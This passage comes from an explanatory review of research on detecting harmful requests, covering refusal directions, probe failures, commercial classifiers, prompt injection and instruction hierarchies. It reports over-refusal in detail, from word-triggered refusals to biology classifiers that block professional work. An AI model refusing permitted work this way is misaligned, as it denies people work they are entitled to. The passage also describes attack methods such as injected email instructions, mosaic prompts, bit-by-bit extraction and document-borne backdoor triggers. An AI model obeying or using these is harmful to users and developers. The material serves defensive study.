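To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that follow the user's message. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so those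 same instructions resembled other accepted ones.

Subtracting averages at each position gives one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They described a request, such as making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

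The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal, so the direction must be doing more than producing refusals. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because that direction also pushed the model towards "No" when the request was harmful and "No" was the wrong answer. It may simply make the word "No" more likely, whatever the model's judgement. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work superficially, by producing the words models use to refuse.

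Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get an answer from Qwen2. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. The signal also changed little when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions. It may therefore still mark triggered requests as harmful in a backdoored model, such as the Llama 2 model that Li and colleagues studied.

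Harmfulness and refusal each involve more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions still had a similar effect, making models refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

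The problem in the two-activation example also affects research on these directions. *HARC* (2026), which builds on the work of Zhao and colleagues, computes both directions from 300 prompts in a collection of harmful instructions and 300 in a collection of ordinary chat. The two collections differ in style as well as in harm, so the directions may partly reflect style.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar prompts

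Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that real probes can fail much like the one in the example. They trained 14 probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion weights. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same collections, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. The researchers then tried three collections that the probes had never seen. These are four of the results:

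| Model (weights) | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy, same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

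None of the 14 probes caught half of the harmful prompts in either unseen collection. The probe on the largest Llama model flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench ones. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain that, so the probe's direction was probably wrong as well. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would produce similar results.

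Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. In one, a classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, with no access to the model, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections. A probe's high accuracy on those collections is therefore no evidence that it detects harm.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. They conclude that the probes relied on how the instructions were phrased. The rewording test is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy suggests, because these probes tended to label anything unfamiliar as harmless, which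 was the correct label here. Rewording the harmful originals as well would have helped check for this.

The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues call these words "trigger words", although nobody had planted them as a backdoor. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem, nor did using a base model instead of a chat model.

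But when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on the two harmful collections where the probes had failed. The models could evidently use information that the probes had missed. These were easy cases, though, because the researchers asked only about ordinary instructions and openly harmful ones, not about the harmless prompts with alarming words.

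The study therefore shows that probes trained on narrow data generalise badly, but it doesn't show that probes can't work. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on a wider range of data, drawn from 13 collections of attacks and ordinary chat, and always tested them on a collection left out of training. They measured AUC, the same ranking measure as the AUROC in Anthropic's sleeper-agent test, on which guessing scores 50%. A probe for an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 80% and 81% on two unseen collections, which is far better than chance, though not directly comparable with the accuracies above.

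Asking the model to classify the user's message before reading its activations raised both figures by about ten points, though the average gain across collections was at most about four. The average gain was almost the same whether the two permitted labels were "malicious" and "benign" or "A" and "B". But telling the model to read the message carefully cut the AUC on one collection from 83% to 63%. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

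### Refusing because of a word

Models can make the same mistake as the probes when they decide whether to answer. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with a set of requests, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and said the question was not meaningful. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

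Recent models rarely fail this test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), six commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the test's harmless requests. But they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection.

Old tests may have become easy because they are public and developers can train on similar prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) supports this suspicion, since a model's *XSTest* result did little to predict how often it refused newly generated harmless prompts. It also found that models which refused more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

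The problem is worse in subjects where ordinary work sounds dangerous. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused an average of 20% of legitimate biology research requests, and three models refused more than half. Kimi K2.6 barely distinguished harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could help either research or an attack. It refused 91.5% of the harmless requests and 95.3% of the dual-use ones. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests slightly more often than borderline ones.

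The requests in these tests also differ in other ways, so none of the tests isolates the effect of a single word. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) changed one word at a time in harmless requests that models had refused, using eight open models with up to 27 billion weights. Replacing an influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. Since the meaning stayed the same, part of the refusal rate must have come from the vocabulary.

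The researchers also added an unrelated harmful word to the end of requests that the models often answered, which raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the models were mistaken, because an extra word can change what a request seems to ask for. In a similar test with sexual terms and slurs, the models treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of refusals.

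Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a harmful word and the other a neutral word of the same length. Subtracting the activations cancelled out everything else and left a direction that separates harmful words from neutral ones. They then ranked 71,583 words by how far each shifted one model's activations along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked above "bomb" and "gun". The ranking predicted which new words would cause refusals, but it differed between models, so a list made for one model would not fit another well.

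The words in a request don't fully explain whether a model refuses it. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models always answered 263 of the rewritten requests, so they were evidently responding to what an answer would provide and not only to the topic.

A model's response to the same request can also depend on what came before it. Jordan asked nine models for negative opinions about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8% of the time when asked directly, but 0.3% of the time after it had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. All nine models answered less often after the harmless question, although the request was no more harmful. A refusal is therefore a poor guide to whether a model represents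 a request as harmful, as Zhao and colleagues also found by examining activations.

### Classifiers and probes in commercial use

Developers of commercial models add separate detectors, partly because determined attackers can still get past a model's training to refuse. Anthropic described its first such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about which content is allowed.

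*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some attacks had got past the first system by disguising or breaking up the harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone, so the new system assesses the two together. A linear probe checks every conversation as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the conversation, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

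For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05% of all requests, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests it would have been right to refuse, so it would have mistakenly refused at most about 0.05% of harmless requests.

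Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack got answers to all eight with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The first type of system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. That is 0.019 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.005 for the new system. One success is too few to estimate the new system's rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.028. The result is still strong evidence that successful attacks are rare and difficult, although experts outside the paid programme broke an intermediate version with considerable effort and automated tools.

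These probes did much better than those of Wang and colleagues, even without the second stage. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the best one missed about 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic had far more varied training data and a narrower definition of harm, and its probe read every layer and also the model's answer. Its training also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word was less likely to cause a flag. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that it still relied partly on the topic. Its mistakes differed enough from those of a text classifier that combining the two worked better than using either alone.

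### What deployed probes still miss

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave more detail about failures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tested probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, the improved probe the researchers chose for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the text.

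| Type of error | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

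The simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so it fails on long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 20 tokens contributes only one part in 45,000 to the average. The improved probe calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. This risks false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce one high score. Another design, which used the highest score of any single token, wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

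The improved probe still missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks, which were harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7% is also high for a popular service, because it would wrongly flag 70,000 of every 10 million harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe alone only when its score is clearly high or low. Sending the uncertain 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error are wide.

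More training data and a probe with memory seem to help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues described a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe updates its state at every token, so each score takes account of the earlier conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with agents. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, while a separate language model that read the text detected 72.7%. When they replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

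These results probably overstate how well the probe would do in practice. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged up to 5% of harmless conversations, though these were deliberately difficult ones. A language model labelled the passages and left out those it was unsure about, which removed some of the hardest cases. The attackers in the recorded conversations also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

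A detector may also need a new threshold when the model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested what happens when a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the share of harmless prompts above the threshold often changed considerably. Checking only the ranking would have missed most of these failures. Resetting the threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts fixed them.

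### When harmless and harmful requests look alike

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Biologists could hardly use the model for work, even though a programmer might never have noticed the classifiers.

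The model itself was not the main reason harmless requests were blocked. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused very few harmless requests in the general areas the company tested. Anthropic had deliberately set the biology classifier to block requests that were very probably harmless, because it judged that missing a dangerous one could be catastrophic.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. It sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, so much of the earlier blocking had been avoidable. The classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The system card for the later Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

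Better training can't remove all of these errors, because some harmless and harmful requests are for the same information. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that it protects against, and a weapons developer could ask for the same instructions. The difference is what the person intends to do, which may not be clear from the request. Anthropic now runs a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards, so whether a model answers depends partly on who is asking.

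## Can a model tell instructions from the text it is reading?

Some requests are malicious only because of where they come from. An email assistant should forward an invoice if its user asks it to, but not if the request appears in an email from a stranger. Probes that look for harmful requests are little help here, because the wording is harmless in both cases. The model must also tell its user's commands apart from sentences in a document that the user gave it.

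Prompt injection exploits models' failure to tell instructions from the text they are reading, but models also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated email program that ran on one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The model was instructed to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, about a team-building event, asked the reader to confirm receipt, and the model issued a command to send the confirmation.

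### One sequence of tokens

An assistant's input comes from several sources. The developer writes a system message with general instructions, the user types requests, and tools return web pages, files or emails. The software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, adding special tokens that mark where each part begins and its role. The model then predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

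The markers are only tokens. Nothing in a standard model prevents text in a web page from influencing the model's next command, and blocking all such influence would also stop the model from using the page to answer the user's question. A word also has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network) wherever it occurs, so the model has to use context to distinguish "delete" in a user's request from "delete" in a web page.

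Models learn during training what the markers mean. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that developers train for this deliberately, and that ordinary conversation data has a similar effect because the assistants in it almost always follow the system message. A marker is therefore a strong cue about how much influence the text after it should have, but it cannot enforce that. If the software puts the wrong marker on a document, the model will give it too much influence.

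### How databases keep commands and data apart

Database programmers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. If a website looks up customers by name and inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database executes as a further command. This is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in.

Parameterised queries solve the problem. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database never interprets the name as part of the command, whatever the visitor typed.

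Developers can't do the same with a language model. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix exists. A model only predicts the next token, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete solution.

The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but the article argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

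Models still have some information about which text is an instruction and which is data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. In half of the examples, they replaced the data with another instruction, so that wording alone would not distinguish the two. The probes became reliable after several layers. As with harmful requests, the model has an internal signal that doesn't always determine what it does.

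### Measuring the separation

The 2024 study by Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data, using harmless questions instead of attacks. Let s be the instructions, d the data and x an extra question. Let g(s, d) be the probabilities of the model's possible answers. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))],

where D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. The first set is for the question placed in the data, and the second is for the same question placed in the instructions. A model that ignored the boundary would answer in the same way both times and score 0.

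A model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute this directly, so the researchers looked for a single word that would show it had answered the extra question. In one example, the model must judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra question asks what a group of crows is called. "Murder" is very unlikely to appear in a judgement about a product launch, so if it does, the model has answered the extra question.

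The researchers ran 9,160 such examples with the question in each position and calculated two figures. Utility is the share of examples in which the model answers the question when it is part of the instructions. Separation is the share of those answered questions that the model does not answer when they are in the data. These are the results for seven of the nine models:

| Model | Separation | Utility | Separation after fine-tuning | Utility after fine-tuning |
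|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 73.2% | 36.7% | 95.0% | 30.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 56.9% | 46.7% | 96.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 44.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 30.8% | 86.0% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 79.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

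The more capable models often did worse, although all of the models tested are now old. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models drop the extra question because they struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger models do both.

A rough calculation supports this for the Gemma models. If a model can't tell the two positions apart and answers a random share u of the questions in either one, its separation score will be 1 − u. For the smaller Gemma model that is 63%, not far below its actual score of 73.2%, so much of its apparent separation could be a failure to answer. Llama 2 would score 17% on this assumption but scored 44.3%, so it probably separates instructions from data better than Gemma does, despite its lower score. Failure to answer can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5 had a much higher separation score than GPT-4 even though their utility was similar.

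The test was also somewhat unfair to the models. It put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user's message, but developers train assistants to answer users' questions. When a prompt explained which block was data, GPT-4's separation rose to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to write much of the test. Even so, it answered roughly 400 questions that it should have treated as data.

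Better prompts helped the seven open models less, raising their average separation from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised it to 95.5% but lowered average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 answered only 16.5% of the extra questions even when they were part of its instructions, so it had apparently learned to ignore extra questions in general.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

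Another approach is to train a model to give instructions from some sources priority over others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message above the user, and the user above web pages and other tool output. The model was still supposed to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales assistant speak Spanish.

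The researchers created training examples with compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split up a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also trained a second model to confuse the first, and used it to write the instructions they hid in search results.

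Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data. Merely describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests that resemble attacks, because it refused or ignored more of them. Wallace and colleagues also expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

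The training taught the model never to follow instructions it found while browsing or using tools. That rule is too strict for many agents. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page, the agent has to follow instructions written by a stranger. It then has to judge whether each step serves the user's request, which is harder than checking where the step came from.

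Later researchers have added more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, and its training method penalises severe violations more heavily than minor ones. More levels allow finer rules about whose instructions take priority, but the model still has to learn those rules from examples.

### Rotating the data

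*ASIDE* changes the network so that a token looks different depending on its role. Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings, while the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. In numbers, the rotation turns

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) into (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

The rotation adds no new weights to the model. The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate, so an email program could label every incoming email as data. An attacker can write anything in an email, including imitation role markers, but can't undo the rotation.

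Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 examples that contained no attacks. The rotation raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same training without it. The largest gain was for a Mistral model whose utility also fell, from 45.0% to 25.3%, so part of that gain may come from the model answering fewer questions. Utility changed less in the other models.

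The rotation also made prompt injection less successful, although the models had no training against it. These are average attack success rates across the six models:

| Where the injected instruction was | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| In emails, web pages, tables and other text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| In code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| After the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

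To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected tokens normal embeddings and left everything else unchanged. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

The rotation is still much weaker than a parameterised query. It gives the model clear information about each token's role, but the model has to learn to use that information. Zverev and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 that indicates an instruction. This direction was wrongly active on 39% of the injected tokens without rotation, and still on 15% with it.

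They tested only single requests with existing collections of attacks, so the results don't show how well the method would work in long conversations or against attackers who adapt to it. The method also requires software that can separate trusted text from untrusted text. That is easy for an email program but harder for a general chatbot, where a user may paste a stranger's document into the same message as their own request.

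### How often does prompt injection work now?

Commercial models became much more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests from April, reports that when models were operating a computer, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against the newer Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own results that attackers who tried repeatedly got past Opus 4.6's defences more than half the time.

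Anthropic reported further progress in July with Opus 5. In its tests of agent safety, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

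Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. If the true success rate were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, a test of this size would still find no successes about 5% of the time. The test also covers only the attacks its designers thought of. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

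If every attempt in every scenario were equally likely to work, Gray Swan's 2.0% would mean that each attempt succeeds only about 0.13% of the time. But the successes could also come from a few scenarios in which the attack works easily, as they did with the rare-string trigger in Hu and colleagues' agents. An attacker who found one of those scenarios could exploit it repeatedly.

Even a very low attack success rate matters for agents that read a great deal. Suppose a company's agents read 10 million web pages a day, and one page in 10,000 contains an injection as effective as those in the computer-use test. The agents would meet 1,000 attacks a day, of which 178 would succeed at a rate of 17.8% and about four at 0.43%. At the lower rate, an individual user would be fairly safe, but the company would still have to deal with several hijacked agents every day.

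An attacker who targets one person can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent success rate of 0.43%, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0043)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 35%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who can see what fails may do better than this. But failures also leave evidence, and David C recommends logging what an agent does and looking for failed commands, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

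### Triggers inside documents

A document can carry a backdoor's trigger as well as an injected instruction. If an attacker puts a rare trigger string on a web page, a user can expose a backdoored agent to it just by asking the agent to read that page. In Hu and colleagues' agents, however, the rare string seldom activated the backdoor on any single attempt.

Training a model to ignore instructions in documents may not help against a trigger planted in its training data, because the trigger doesn't have to be an instruction. It can look like an identifier in a log file.

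The effect of rotating the data is less clear. The model would have learned the trigger with normal embeddings during pretraining, but the same tokens in a document would have rotated embeddings. This mismatch might weaken the backdoor, or fine-tuning might teach the model to recognise the rotated trigger too. Zverev and colleagues did not test models with backdoors.

Separating instructions from data can't help when the user supplies the trigger, such as the file path that activated Hu and colleagues' agents.

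A safer approach to text from strangers is to limit what the agent can do after reading it. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads a stranger's email could summarise it but not search the user's private files. This would limit the damage from both injected instructions and hidden triggers, but it would rule out some of the most useful tasks, such as answering a stranger's question with information from those files.

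## Is reliable separation impossible in principle?

Detectors keep improving, but there are two main arguments that they will never separate malicious requests from harmless ones without errors. One is that a detector may lack the information it needs, since honest and malicious people can send exactly the same words. The other is that it may not have enough time to work out what a disguised request means.

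### The same words from different people

Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant an identical request, and 10 of them want to use the answer to hurt someone. A rule based only on the text can't distinguish those 10 from the other 990. Answering everyone helps the 10, and refusing everyone turns away 990 honest people. Answering 30% of the requests at random would serve 297 honest people and 3 malicious ones on average, the same 99-to-1 ratio as in the full group.

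A larger model or a better probe would do no better, because the model's activations would also be the same for all 1,000 people. The developer can only decide whether answering is worth the risk. If each honest person gains a benefit B from the answer and each malicious person causes harm H, answering does more good than harm when

990 × B > 10 × H,

or when H is less than 99 times B. If the possible harm is a pandemic, it can make sense to refuse a request that is very probably harmless, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

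Real requests can be this ambiguous. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) discusses a prompt from a standard test set that asks for an email requesting someone's login details. The test set labels the prompt harmless, but a phisher could send a model the same prompt word for word. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need to know this, and so might someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system.

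The argument applies in full only when malicious and honest requests have identical text. If malicious people used a certain wording three times as often as honest people, a request with that wording would have about a 3% chance of being malicious instead of 1%. But attackers can copy honest wording and, as Wybitul points out, invent a reassuring context. Many other requests are openly harmful, and missing information does not explain a detector's failure to catch those.

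### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call these mosaic prompts. One of their examples is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Each of its functions can have ordinary uses, so an attacker could request them in separate conversations. A filter that sees one conversation at a time could judge every part correctly and still fail to stop the attack.

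Even if a model could answer only "yes" or "no", a user could extract a forbidden text by asking for one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, and each answer would be harmless by itself. This assumes that the model can encode the text in binary and that no filter blocks the questions.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know how the parts fit together. Someone who assembles a dangerous text letter by letter must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the model. Mosaic prompts are more useful to an attacker who has a plan but can't carry out some of the steps. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies attackers of this kind, who have a weak model of their own and access to a stronger one with safeguards.

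Glukhov and colleagues also prove, more broadly, that a filter judging answers by their meaning must allow either everything or nothing. They require the filter to block a forbidden text even in code, if the reader can decode it. Any permitted text could be a forbidden one in some code, and the filter has no information about which codes the reader has, so forbidding even one text would mean blocking all of them. This standard is too strict to be a useful guide, because if a code is so elaborate that its codebook contains the dangerous information, the reader doesn't need the model. The result is more worrying for short, simple codes, which a capable model can apply to a long answer.

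### What identity, history and later actions add

Information from outside the text can separate people who send the same request. Suppose the provider asks all 1,000 people for proof of their profession, and 90% of the honest people can supply it but only one of the 10 malicious people can. If the provider answered only people who supplied proof, it would serve 891 honest people and one malicious one, and turn away 99 honest people.

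Wybitul proposes checks that depend on the topic, such as an identity check for moderately risky subjects and a biosafety certificate for the most dangerous ones. Identity checks can cost less than $2 per user. Even if the provider required verification for every question about pathogens, Wybitul estimates that this would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the provider would hold records linking named people to sensitive questions, and researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates could lose access.

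A certificate is also better evidence of who someone is than of what they intend to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore suggests that developers could also review a statement of intended use, much as research institutions review proposals for dual-use experiments.

A user's history can expose mosaic prompts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* describes people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers. Each request looked ordinary, and the provider could recognise the scheme only by comparing many conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) tests a defence that finds earlier requests that seem to serve the same aim as a new one and shows them all to the classifier. A small search model trained for this purpose helped classifiers catch more harmful aims than much larger general-purpose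 search models did. An attacker could still spread the requests over several accounts or companies.

A user's later actions can reveal a purpose that the text of the request did not. If the person who asked for the login email then tells the assistant to send it to thousands of strangers, the purpose is clear. The assistant has already written the email by then, but there is still time to stop it from being sent. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, managed with access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

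### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

The computational argument concerns prompts that do differ, but in a way the filter can't detect in the time it has. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can happen under certain conditions. The filter checks prompts before they reach the model, and runs much faster than the model. Its developers may have trained it on the model's answers, but in use it can't access the model's weights. It must also let ordinary prompts through, and these must vary greatly.

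Their Theorem 1 is that, for any source of such ordinary prompts, there is a model and a way of generating malicious prompts that the model obeys but no filter of this kind can distinguish from ordinary ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Making one is quick. The version in the proof, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, uses the number

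s = r^(2^t) mod n

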